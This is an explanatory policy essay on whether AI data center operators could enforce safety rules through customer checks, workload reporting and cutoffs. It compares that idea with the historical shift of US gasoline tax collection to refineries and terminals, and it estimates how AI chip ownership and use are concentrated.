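# Data center operators as enforcement points for AI safety rules

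## Who runs AI data centers and which safety rules they could help enforce

An AI data center houses specialized chips that firms use to train AI models and run them for users. The chips' processing power is called compute. An operator is a firm that controls these chips, whether it rents them out or uses them itself. A fairly small number of operators control most of the large data centers, and since about 2023 researchers and some legislators have proposed that they help enforce AI safety rules. Operators would have to check who their customers are, report very large workloads to the government, and cut off customers who break the rules. Many states tax motor fuel in a similar way, collecting the tax from a few refiners and fuel terminals instead of from thousands of filling stations.

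The main AI safety laws in the United States and Europe place their duties on developers, the firms that train the models, rather than on data center operators. Whether operators could usefully help enforce safety rules depends on what they can see and what they can stop, and both differ a good deal between layers of a data center.

### The layers, from the building up

The site landlord, at the bottom, supplies building, power and cooling to a tenant who owns the chips, an arrangement called colocation. A landlord knows who signed the lease, who enters the building and how much electricity the tenant draws. It can't log in to the machines, but it can cut the power, which stops everything in the hall, including lawful work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the first paper to set out a full enforcement role for operators, cites classifiers that use power draw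 alone to distinguish kinds of heavy computing. But a landlord's meter typically covers a tenant's whole space, which makes the kinds of computing harder to tell apart.

The chip owner is usually also the operator. Sometimes a leasing company holds legal title and could repossess the hardware if payments stopped, but it knows little beyond what its own contract covers. Enforcement depends on who administers the machines. A developer that runs its own chips, as Meta does, is an in-house operator, and no outsider controls its access to the hardware.

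A cloud provider rents computing to outside customers over a network. It has each customer's name, billing address, payment details and internet addresses, though a determined customer can fake some of these. It also knows which chips the customer rented and for how many hours, which the customer can hardly falsify because the bill depends on it. Mainly to keep the service running well, it monitors power use, traffic between machines and often how busy each chip is. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and found that they often collected such data already. A provider normally cannot read customers' code and data, because it has designed its service to keep them private. Revoking an account is routine, but a provider cannot currently stop one particular model and leave the customer's other work running without inspecting their code or data, because it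 does not know which workload is which model.

Resellers rent computing from a cloud provider and rent it out to others. The provider's customer is the reseller, so the provider does not see who the end users are. The reseller knows their names and can end their contracts, but the provider can stop one of them only by cutting off the reseller and all its other clients.

The developer has the information most relevant to safety rules: what data went into a model, how it did in tests for dangerous abilities, and what restrictions are in place. It can also retrain the model or withdraw it from sale. But it loses control once the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) are openly released or stolen. Anyone with enough chips can then run a copy, and the only firm that can stop that copy is the one operating those chips.

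### Why so many chips sit in so few places

Training a large model means doing simple arithmetic an enormous number of times. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the American state laws described below apply to models trained with more than 10^26 of them. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of that size would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the cutting edge in 2024, for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed. (At the H100's advertised 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations a second the sum comes out nearer 40,000. Either way it fills a very large building.)

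All of these chips work on the same model and must keep exchanging results. Slow links leave expensive hardware idle, so builders pack the chips together on very fast networks. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large system required chips in one place. That requirement is less strict now because developers can join several sites by dedicated fiber for a single run. Each site is still huge, however, and only a firm with a great deal of money can build or rent them.

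Each copy of a finished model fits on a modest group of chips and answers questions independently, so copies can run in different cities. More users require more copies, and faster answers require more hardware. Power, cooling and land cost less per chip in bulk, and many developers prefer renting to paying for a site up front. Popular services therefore run on large operators' machines. Hardly anyone would notice a single copy serving a handful of people, which limits what operators could catch.

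### The duties now on developers

California was the first American state to act. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers any firm that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Such a firm must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. If it and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects unreleased weights. These duties have applied since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

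New York's version follows California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended text on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed two of the stronger provisions in the original, a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York also added a disclosure requirement of its own. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file a statement identifying itself and its owners, including anyone who holds 5 percent or more if the company is private, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

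The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. Its strictest tier, for models with "systemic risk", starts at 10^25 operations, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank comparison of state and international rules, lists four duties in that tier: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting incidents, and cybersecurity. The European Commission says firms must also notify it when they learn they are developing such a model. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and it can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU has since postponed separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems. While that change was being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much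 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that it did not directly affect the powers over model providers.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Developers | Developers | Model providers |
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or designation |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under a voluntary code |
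| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force and enforceable |

None of the three laws imposes duties on companies for operating data centers. CSIS reads all three this way, and the definitions support that reading. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model or initiated the training, which does not describe a firm that rents chips to the developer. Google, for example, has duties under these laws for the models it trains, but not for renting chips for someone else's training run. The New York act penalizes "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a filed statement, but only large developers have a duty to file, so the penalty does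 not apply to a company just for providing cloud services.

Illinois has since joined the other two states (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Its law covers developers and the outside evaluators who examine their models, but again not operators. All three state laws may be short-lived. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators had a draft in September 2026 that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models.

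### Banks, airlines and the idea of an intermediary

These laws depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. A developer counts its own training compute, writes its own framework and makes the first decision about whether an incident has occurred. Heim and colleagues argue that self-reports may be unreliable because firms have growing incentives to obscure their results, and that a government with no other source of information will struggle to notice.

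Governments have dealt with the same problem in other industries by using regulatory intermediaries, private firms that the law requires to check or constrain the conduct of others. Anti-money-laundering rules make banks verify who their clients are, keep records and act against illicit flows of money. Aviation rules make airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. The arrangement suits the state because the intermediary already deals with the customer, keeps most of the records for its own purposes, and controls something the customer needs. Inspectors can then concentrate on the banks and leave them to check most account holders. Cloud providers already do some work like this. For example, laws on child sexual abuse material require them to report what they detect.

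Far fewer firms can host frontier training than can offer bank accounts, and each has few customers who use that much compute, so they could check those customers thoroughly without affecting ordinary users. But they would have less of the information they need than airlines and banks do. An airline compares a passport with a list, and a bank sees the sum, the sender and the recipient. A cloud provider may see that a customer kept 50,000 chips busy for three months, but its records don't show whether the resulting model can help someone make a pathogen.

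### Four roles for operators

In a 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues divided the work of cloud providers into four roles. Egan and Heim had proposed know-your-customer checks for large cloud customers a year earlier, as had Microsoft. Heim and colleagues included these checks in a wider scheme and examined whether providers could carry out each part with their existing tools.

*Securing* means protecting models and data against theft and sabotage. Providers already do this with guards and locks on the premises and firewalls on the network. The paper rates this protection as probably adequate against opportunists if the customer does its part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

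*Record keeping* means retaining high-level information on who used how much computing power. This is comparatively easy, since billing requires most of the same information. Record keeping is distinct from reporting. A provider might keep its records for years and hand them over only on a lawful request, or the law might require it to report unprompted when a customer starts a very large training run.

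*Verifying* means the provider checks that customers are who they claim to be and that their workloads match what they have declared. According to the paper, providers can probably recognize large-scale training and estimate its size from data they already have. Checking details, such as which data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, would today require access to confidential code and data. Special hardware features may one day let a customer prove such facts without revealing the code or data, but in 2024 nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

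*Enforcing* means limiting or refusing compute. The paper separates it from verifying because the evidence for a cutoff may come from the police or an intelligence agency, and a violation that the provider discovers may call for a fine or an inquiry rather than a cutoff.

Heim and colleagues present all this as a complement to duties on developers. In one of their examples, the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a threshold, and a customer with a vast cluster declares that it is training several small models, each below the threshold. The provider compares the declaration with what the machines did and flags any mismatch. Before giving the customer access to the chips, the provider could also ask for proof that the customer has notified the government.

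Of the duties now in force, data center operators could mostly help enforce those that depend on finding out which developers are subject to the rules and whether they have come forward. Operators could help establish whether a developer has crossed 10^26 operations, and so whether SB 53 applies to it, although a developer that splits its training and fine-tuning between two providers shows each of them only part of the total. New York's regulator must publish a list of the developers that have filed their ownership statements, so a cloud provider could look a customer up before renting it a cluster. But no operator can tell from power draw and network traffic whether a developer has met the central duties of assessing risk honestly and following its own framework.

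Rules are harder to enforce when a developer runs its own data centers. The paper insists that a company should not escape the rules by labeling its own use "internal", and that requirement is simple enough to write into law. But an operator's records are valuable because they come from someone other than the developer. When the operator and developer are the same firm, a regulator would need auditors or inspectors to get an independent check.

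### What became of the proposal

The paper used Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, as its case study. The order required firms to report the existence and location of very large clusters. It also directed the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those training frontier models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend those rules to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

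California nearly imposed legal duties on operators. SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, would have required anyone operating a computing cluster to adopt written policies for customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In the part of his veto message that CSIS quotes, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He was objecting to the threshold, so the veto is weak evidence on whether operator duties could have passed by themselves. Later drafters still dropped those duties. According to CSIS, even the European legislators who wanted the strictest rules for models never considered imposing duties on compute providers.

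Using data center operators to enforce AI safety rules remains mostly a proposal. The rules that have bound operators in practice come largely from export control and national security, and were not written to make models safer. Experience with them can show whether a provider is able to screen its customers or trace a chip, but not whether such checks would improve model safety.

### Identify, report, shut down

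Three of the four roles each create a separate duty. The fourth, securing, is excluded because it protects the developer from thieves and does not check the developer's own conduct.

A duty to identify, usually called know-your-customer or KYC, requires an operator to verify who a customer is, which person or firm ultimately owns or controls it (the beneficial owner) and what it wants the service for. The operator needs documents and some investigation but doesn't need to see the workload. A duty to report requires the operator to measure what customers do with the chips and to tell the government when a workload passes a threshold. An error subjects the customer to an inquiry and perhaps some loss of confidentiality. A duty to shut down requires the operator to refuse or withdraw service or, in milder forms, to slow a workload until it is approved. Somebody must first decide that a violation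 has occurred, and a mistake can halt a lawful business.

A government can impose one of these without the others. Under Executive Order 14110 and the rules proposed to carry it out, a cloud provider would have had to report a foreign customer's frontier training run, but Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to require the provider to stop it.

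## How fuel tax came to be collected at a few upstream points

The American gasoline tax is a good test of whether it matters which firms in a supply chain carry a duty, because Congress twice moved the point of collection, the stage at which a tax falls due. Refiners and importers paid the tax from 1932. In 1959 Congress let wholesalers take over much of this duty, which spread it across thousands of firms. Congress moved the duty back up the chain in 1988, after organized crime had learned to profit from the arrangement.

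### From refiners to wholesalers

The early tax, which economists call a manufacturer's excise tax, was due when a refiner or importer first sold the gasoline. The Congressional Research Service (2004) explains that the government charges it at production because collecting it there is more efficient, although drivers pay much of it through higher pump prices.

Independent wholesalers had a fair complaint that they paid the tax sooner than large oil companies did. They paid it as part of the price when they bought gasoline, and got the money back only when they resold it. A large oil company with its own depots could move gasoline most of the way to the filling station before it sold the gasoline and had to pay the tax. In 1959 Congress responded by widening the legal definition of a "producer" to include wholesale distributors, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report to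 the Congress on Evasion of the Federal Gasoline Excise Tax* (1987).

From then on, a wholesaler could file a form with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), receive a registration number, and buy gasoline tax-free from a refiner or any other registered firm. The tax was due when a registered firm sold to an unregistered one, often a filling station. In 1984 Congress extended this right to retail chains with ten or more stations. By the end of this system, about 12,000 firms were registered, and about 8,000 of them sent in tax.

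The arrangement seems to have done little harm while the tax was low. The tax was 4 cents a gallon from 1959 until April 1983, when it rose to 9 cents, according to a Federal Highway Administration rate table. In January 1985 the agency's head, Ray Barnhart, discovered that revenue had not risen as expected. Hagquist's *Fuel Tax Hijacking* reports that neither the Treasury nor the IRS could give him a legitimate explanation. A study reviewed by the National Academies compared national gasoline consumption with the gallons that firms paid tax on. Legal exemptions could explain the gap it found for 1979–1982, but the gap for 1984–1986 was about four times as large. Such comparisons are rough, however. When Treasury staff tried to extend one past 1986, the method implied that in some years the IRS had collected more tax than taxpayers owed.

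### How a daisy chain worked

The usual fraud was called a daisy chain. At the 1987 federal tax rate of 9.1 cents a gallon, a truckload of 8,000 gallons of gasoline carried $728 in tax. If the gasoline itself cost 50 cents a gallon, the load cost $4,000 before tax.

1. Company A, which has a registration number, buys the load from a refiner for $4,000. It owes no tax because it is registered.
2. A sells the load to B, B sells it to C, and C sells it to D. All of them are registered, so none of these sales is taxable. They happen only on paper and the gasoline stays where it is. Some of the companies are just post office boxes, with no assets and with officers who live abroad.
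3. D sells the load to an unregistered filling station at a price that supposedly includes the tax. D now owes the IRS $728.
4. A truck takes the gasoline straight from the storage terminal to the station.
5. D sends the IRS nothing and disappears. Investigators called a company in D's position the "burn company".

The organizers could keep the $728 or share it. If D cut its price by 3 cents a gallon, the station saved $240 and the organizers kept $488. Honest stations nearby then had to compete with a rival that paid 3 cents a gallon less for fuel. The Treasury warned that a dealer might have to choose between buying from a suspect source and leaving the business, so the fraud tended to gain new customers.

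An auditor who visited the station would find an invoice that included the tax. To find D, the auditor had to trace the gasoline's ownership through every paper sale, either back from the station or forward from the refinery, long after drivers had burned the fuel. Even then, D would probably have no money left for the government to collect.

In fiscal year 1986 the IRS examined 7.1 percent of the 33,792 returns that reported gasoline tax and proposed $36 million in adjustments and penalties. But a burn company might never have filed a return, and the Treasury admitted that the IRS had no effective way to spot such firms quickly.

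### How much the government was losing

The Treasury estimated the total loss at about $250 million a year, a little under 3 percent of what the tax brought in. It attributed about $100 million of this to organized evasion. The rest came from firms that underreported their sales, by mistake or in the hope of escaping an audit, and from struggling firms that reported the tax correctly but spent the money on other bills.

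These numbers are rough. The Treasury pieced them together from federal cases and state reports, assuming that a buyer who cheated a state generally cheated the federal government too. The state reports also varied widely. New York appeared to be losing the tax on about 20 percent of its gasoline, California on about 5 percent and Florida on less than 1 percent.

One witness suggested that the true loss was much larger. In July 1986 the man, who was in the federal witness protection program, told a House subcommittee that he had sold gasoline in four states with an organized crime family and made $8 million a week from evaded federal, state and local taxes. At that rate, his operation alone would have made more than $400 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's national estimate, though he may have been describing his best weeks. He also said that he could not have run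 the scheme if the tax had been due when gasoline left the refinery.

### Moving the tax to the terminal

Congress made nearly that change in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, effective January 1, 1988. Most gasoline leaves a refinery in bulk and goes to a terminal, a group of large tanks where tanker trucks load. The new rules required the refiner, importer or terminal operator to pay the tax when the gasoline left the refinery or terminal, but bulk shipments to a registered terminal remained tax-free. Later buyers paid a price that already included the tax, so a string of shell companies outside the terminal had no untaxed gasoline to pass along.

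In a 1987 report, the Treasury predicted that the number of taxpayers to audit would fall from about 8,200 to between 200 and 300. This was too optimistic, and by March 1988 the department was telling senators to expect a drop from about 8,000 to 1,000, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Collection of Federal Fuel Taxes* (1988). The Federal Highway Administration later gave the same figures. Still, the IRS expected its existing number of audits to now cover over half of gasoline taxpayers.

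Dennis Ross, a Treasury tax official, gave the senators four reasons to expect better compliance. Gasoline would change hands fewer times before being taxed, taxable sales would be fewer and larger, fewer firms could buy tax-free, and firms near the top of the supply chain tended to be financially sounder and to keep better records.

Several states had already moved their own fuel taxes upstream, and the Treasury collected their results.

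| State and tax | Old point of collection | New point of collection | Revenue gain in first full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, gasoline | Distributor | Import into the state | 21.5% (sales tax), 24.5% (excise) |
| Michigan, gasoline sales tax | Retailer | Import into the state | 20% |
| Maryland, diesel excise | End user | Wholesaler | 20% |
| Maine, diesel excise | Retailer | Wholesaler | 38% |
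| Florida, gasoline excise | Retailer | First sale in the state | $9.8 million |

The Treasury named Florida as the exception to a general pattern of substantial gains, and noted that there had been little evidence of organized evasion there beforehand. This fits well with the explanation that moving the point of collection raises revenue by recovering evaded tax. But the table compares each state only with its own previous year and does not adjust for changes in fuel prices or in the quantity sold. This matters most for the sales taxes, since their revenue can rise with the price of gasoline even if compliance stays the same. California had also changed its system, in July 1986, but had no revenue figure to report yet.

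### Why bonds and background checks were not enough

The Treasury considered keeping the old system and policing it better. One option was to make every distributor post a bond, a guarantee that would cover the tax if the firm failed to pay. In October 1987, the House passed a version of this that would have let wholesalers keep buying tax-free if they offered a bond or other proof that they could pay.

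The Treasury objected that a bond helps only after the government has worked out who owes what, which was the expensive part in a daisy chain. A firm might also let its bond lapse after registering. The Treasury estimated that the House version would cost at least $279 million over five years, and more if evaders got used to it. But it accepted that bonds could help alongside other measures by ensuring there was money to collect when auditors found unpaid tax.

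Closer vetting of applicants had a different weakness. Criminal groups could bribe or threaten an honest dealer into applying for them, or buy a registration from a legitimate distributor. The IRS could check a firm thoroughly when it applied and still not know who controlled it a year later.

More audits would have helped somewhat, but the Treasury thought they would be costly for the government, intrusive for law-abiding firms and still not fully effective. All of these measures left thousands of firms free to pass untaxed gasoline to one another. Moving the tax upstream took most of those firms out of the untaxed trade, so the IRS no longer had to judge their honesty.

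### The people who had to pay first and claim back

Moving the tax upstream made exemptions harder to apply, because nobody at a terminal knows whether a gallon will go into a commuter's car, a tractor or a school bus. Farms and state and local governments, which were exempt from the gasoline tax, now often had to buy fuel with the tax included in the price and claim a refund. They could usually claim only once a year, or quarterly if the government owed them at least $1,000, and they received no interest.

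The anger at the Senate hearing was mostly about diesel, since Congress was about to move that tax too, from retailers to wholesalers. The Treasury estimated that the average farm would be lending the government about $340 a year. The sum was not large, but farm foreclosures were high and 52 senators had sponsored bills to change the rules. Ellis Edwards, Oklahoma's state treasurer, pointed out that although the IRS might have fewer taxpayers to watch, some 83,000 units of government could now file for refunds.

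Wholesalers were also unhappy. Jerdy Gary, who ran a fuel business in Texas, explained that if he bought a load on the day of the hearing, he would have to pay his supplier, tax included, by March 26. The supplier did not have to pass the tax on to the government until April 9. Gary said this cost him about $67,000 a month in cash flow. Much the same complaint had persuaded Congress to move the tax downstream in 1959.

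Some senators proposed letting exempt buyers purchase gasoline tax-free if they signed a certificate saying how they would use it. The Treasury opposed this, and also opposed tax-free retail sales of diesel. Fuel often passes through several firms on its way to a farm or a town. If each firm could rely on a certificate from the next, the IRS would again have to trace the fuel through paperwork, and someone could divert it even if the first person to sign had been honest.

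Congress partly gave way later in 1988. It allowed wholesalers to sell gasoline tax-free to state and local governments and claim the refunds themselves, and it let farmers and other off-road users buy diesel tax-free again.

### An unconfirmed forecast

Just before the new system took effect, the Treasury forecast that it would eliminate about 80 percent of gasoline tax evasion, or $200 million of the $250 million evaded each year.

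Four years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for evidence that the prediction had come true. GAO concluded in *Status of Efforts to Curb Motor Fuel Tax Evasion* (1992) that nobody had the data to tell. Gasoline tax deposits in the main highway account were about $7.8 billion in 1986, $8.1 billion in 1989 and $7.8 billion again in 1990. These totals are weak evidence of changes in evasion, because the economy affects how much people drive and changes in refund rules affect when money arrives.

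A Treasury official told GAO that the available statistics could not reveal evasion unless it exceeded about 10 billion gallons a year, or $910 million at the old tax rate. The Treasury's estimate of the total loss was less than a third of that, so the national figures might not have shown a change even if the reform had ended all evasion immediately.

IRS examiners and the main oil industry association believed evasion had fallen, but the Justice Department thought up to $1 billion a year in motor fuel taxes still went unpaid. GAO suspected this estimate was too high because prosecutors mostly see the worst offenders. Some fraud did continue. Prosecutors charged four men over a New York daisy chain that sold more than 133 million untaxed gallons between 1989 and 1991, according to *Fuel Tax Evasion Highlights*.

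GAO nonetheless thought the logic of moving collection upstream was strong, and suggested that Congress consider taxing gasoline at the refinery. The industry objected that firms would have money tied up in tax for longer while gasoline traveled to market. Estimates of that cost were no more than about a tenth of a cent per gallon.

### Does it matter who sends in the money?

In standard economic theory, the side of a market that hands over a tax doesn't affect who ultimately bears it. A retailer taxed on fuel adds the tax to its price, while a taxed wholesaler charges the retailer more, and the retailer passes that on. Since drivers pay the same either way, the theory implies that the government should collect the tax wherever doing so is cheapest.

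Economists led by Wojciech Kopczuk showed that this breaks down when some firms can evade more easily than others. In Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues (2013), in *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?*, the simplest version of the argument starts with identical retailers who compete freely. Each sells *q* gallons and hides *e* of them from the tax authority. Hiding a gallon saves the tax on it but costs something in concealment and risk of penalties, and that cost rises with each further gallon, so a firm stops when hiding one more would cost as much as the tax. Competition forces the firms to pass their savings on to customers. If wholesale prices stay fixed, a tax increase of 1 cent then raises the pump price by

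1 − *e*/*q* cents.

If retailers hide one gallon in ten, each cent of tax raises the price by 0.9 cents. If wholesalers hide only one gallon in fifty, moving the tax to them raises that figure to 0.98 cents. In this simple version, the point of collection affects the price unless both kinds of firm hide the same share. Researchers can also use pump prices to look for evasion indirectly, because if the full tax shows up in the price, firms are probably paying it.

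The researchers tested this on state diesel taxes. Between 1986 and 2006, states moved the point of collection 29 times. All but one of these moves were upstream, and the exception was New Jersey, which moved it downstream. The researchers compared monthly retail prices before and after such changes, controlling for lasting differences between states, nationwide price movements, taxes in neighboring states, and winter demand for heating oil, which is nearly the same product as diesel.

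A 10-cent tax increase raised the pump price by about 8.8 cents when states collected from retailers, about 9.8 cents when they collected from distributors, and 10.9 cents when they collected from prime suppliers, the firms that hold fuel at the terminals. The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from a full 10 cents.

The amount of fuel on which firms paid tax also rose, by 6.7 percent when a state moved collection from retailers to distributors and by 8.2 percent when it moved collection from retailers to prime suppliers. Moving collection from distributors to prime suppliers produced no detectable gain. Most of the benefit seems to have come from moving collection away from retailers, so a regulator may not need to reach the narrowest point in a supply chain to get most of what it wants.

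States did not choose their reforms at random, and a state that moved its tax upstream might have cracked down on evasion in other ways at the same time. The study is somewhat reassuring, because taxed gallons jumped in the year of the change and the share of the tax passed on in pump prices had not been rising beforehand. The version published in 2016, *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?*, still concludes that evasion is the likely explanation. The study is better evidence for upstream collection than the Treasury's table of state results because it covers many more changes and accounts for other influences on prices.

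### What makes a good collection point

**The collectors should be few and solvent.** Having few collectors matters because supervising each firm costs money, whatever its size. The National Academies gives the time and money needed to process many returns and chase late ones as the main disadvantage of collecting from retailers. GAO estimated that about 318 refiners and importers would pay over 90 percent of the gasoline tax if Congress moved the tax to the refinery. Solvency matters because a burn company is useful only if it has nothing to lose and can vanish when the tax bill arrives, which a refiner can't do.

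**Nearly all fuel has to pass through a collection point.** Terminals and refineries are expensive, conspicuous and hard to do without. Imports could still avoid a tax that applied only to domestic refineries, so the law taxes them separately. Under the U.S. Code's *Petroleum Products* (2023), the tax applies when fuel leaves a refinery or terminal, when it enters the United States, and when it is sold to an unregistered buyer if it hasn't already been taxed.

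A tax should be collected where the taxed product is easy to measure, which can be a reason not to move collection further upstream. An IRS task force once suggested taxing crude oil as it arrived at the refinery. GAO pointed out that a barrel of crude yields different amounts of gasoline and diesel depending on the type of oil and the equipment, so officials would have to estimate the tax. There were also more sellers of crude than refiners. The refinery gate is a better collection point because there are few refiners and the product leaving them is already gasoline.

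**A physical event should trigger the duty.** Under the old system, the tax depended on who sold to whom, and a group of shell companies could create as many sales as it liked. A truck loading is harder to invent or repeat. After Congress tightened the law in 1990, the IRS proposed that the firm with a storage contract at the terminal owe the tax when gasoline was loaded. If that firm was unregistered, the terminal operator could owe it too.

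The operator could protect itself by getting the customer's registration number on a signed certificate and checking it, as long as it did not know that anything in the certificate was false. This is quite close to the know-your-customer duty proposed for cloud providers. The fuel rule gives the operator a financial reason to check, but it depends on the government keeping a register that operators can consult, and in early 1992 the IRS had still not finished its database.

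**Exemptions should be rare or easy to verify.** In 1989, more than half of the firms registered to buy gasoline tax-free blended gasohol, a mixture of gasoline and alcohol that Congress taxed at a lower rate. Gasohol was a small part of the market, but the exception for it required the IRS to monitor more than a thousand additional firms.

Diesel was harder still, because only about half of it was taxable. In October 1993, the government began requiring terminals to add red dye to untaxed diesel, so an inspector could look in a truck's tank and see whether the owner had evaded the tax. Reported sales of taxable diesel rose by 25 to 30 percent in the month the program began, according to Kopczuk and colleagues. Exempt users could keep their exemption because officials could check it without relying on paperwork.

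### Where the comparison with computing breaks down

A fuel tax collector multiplies the number of gallons by a rate. Two honest terminal operators with accurate meters will calculate the same tax on the same fuel, and neither has to judge the customer. The proposed duty to report large workloads is similar because it mostly requires counting chips and hours.

Other duties would require the operator to judge conduct, such as whether a customer has described its training run truthfully or broken a safety rule. Such conduct can't be metered as fuel can, and sensible operators could disagree about it. The fuel tax offers little guidance on the duty to shut customers down, because terminal operators never had to decide whether someone was a dangerous driver.

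Refiners and data center operators also have different incentives. A refiner adds the tax to its price and loses little business by complying, as long as its rivals do the same. An operator that turns away a large customer loses all the income from that customer, and a less careful competitor may gain it.

But the biggest difference is how much harm mistakes do. The Treasury accepted a reform that it expected to leave a fifth of the evasion in place, because the remaining loss would be about $50 million a year and the IRS could still try to recover some of it. Someone who pays fuel tax twice can get a refund, but if a data center operator wrongly halts a lawful training run, the developer may lose months of work, which a refund of the rental fee would not make up for.

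A government cannot undo a catastrophe afterwards the way it can collect unpaid tax. If one customer in a hundred evades the checks and trains a model that helps someone cause mass deaths, the other 99 successful checks don't make up for the harm. Fuel auditors can do most of their work after the gasoline is gone, but operators would have to catch the most dangerous cases before or during the computation, when they know least about what the model will be able to do.

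## How much AI computing passes through operators who could be bound

Collecting fuel taxes at terminals worked well mainly because nearly all gasoline passes through one. Data center operators could enforce AI safety rules in a similar way only if they handle most of the computing that matters and customers they turn away can't easily go elsewhere. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimated who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. Two of the biggest users own almost no chips, and the biggest owner rents many of its chips to other firms.

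### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) put Google alone at about 25 percent and all Chinese companies together at just over 5 percent. Epoch counts chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak 8-bit speed of an Nvidia H100 counts as two. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

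These figures are estimates based on company filings, press reports and analysts, and Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. Some of the chips were also not yet installed. But only very large errors would change the main finding that a handful of firms hold most of the supply.

The remaining 24 percent or so includes specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Its data is therefore not enough to work out how many operators a law would have to bind to cover 90 percent of compute. For comparison, about 318 refiners and importers would have paid 90 percent of gasoline tax.

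The owners outside the top five matter because together they held nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, so they had enough chips for nearly a hundred such runs at once, although many of those chips sit in clusters too small to host one. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new capacity doubles about every nine months, so these smaller owners can gain many chips even while their share shrinks.

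### Four places to put the duty

A government could place a duty on the firms that make the chips, run them, house them or train models on them.

| Stage | Number of firms | What they can observe | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Epoch counts chips from five designers | First buyer, type and quantity | Future deliveries |
| Operator | Five own 71% of compute; number of others unknown | Customer, chips, hours and roughly what kind of work | A customer's access, at any time |
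| Site landlord | Unknown | Tenant and electricity use | Power to the whole space |
| Developer | Five to ten at the frontier in the United States | Training data, test results, safeguards | Its own training and services, but not copies outside its control |

Chip making is the most concentrated stage. The five designers are Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and Nvidia's chips make up most of the total. All five are solvent, and physical deliveries of chips are hard to fake. But the seller cannot tell from a sale whether a chip will be used to rank advertisements or train a frontier model. Some chips go first to companies that build servers, so the maker may not even know the eventual operator.

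A chip maker also loses control of its chips when it sells them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, contrasted this with cloud access, which a provider can limit or cut off at any time. They added that a buyer could combine many small purchases, each harmless by itself, into a powerful cluster. Sales records would still help a government find operators, even if chip makers had no duty to supervise how their chips are used.

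Operators are less concentrated than chip makers but meet more of the conditions that made terminals work. They own or control equipment worth billions of dollars, so they can't vanish as the burn companies in the gasoline frauds did. A reseller with a rented server could vanish, which is a reason to put the duty on whoever runs the chips. Operators also already measure the computing they sell, which landlords can't do. Developers are few and know the most, so the choice is mainly between developers and operators.

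### How much of it the leading developers rent

A cloud provider can check a developer from outside only if the developer rents the provider's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, including compute for research, training and running finished models.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main source of chips |
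|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own company |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, account for 48 percent of the total, and the other three companies account for 52 percent. The ranges are wide enough that either group could be larger. Meta has also rented from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025. A duty that applied only to cloud providers would miss roughly half of frontier compute.

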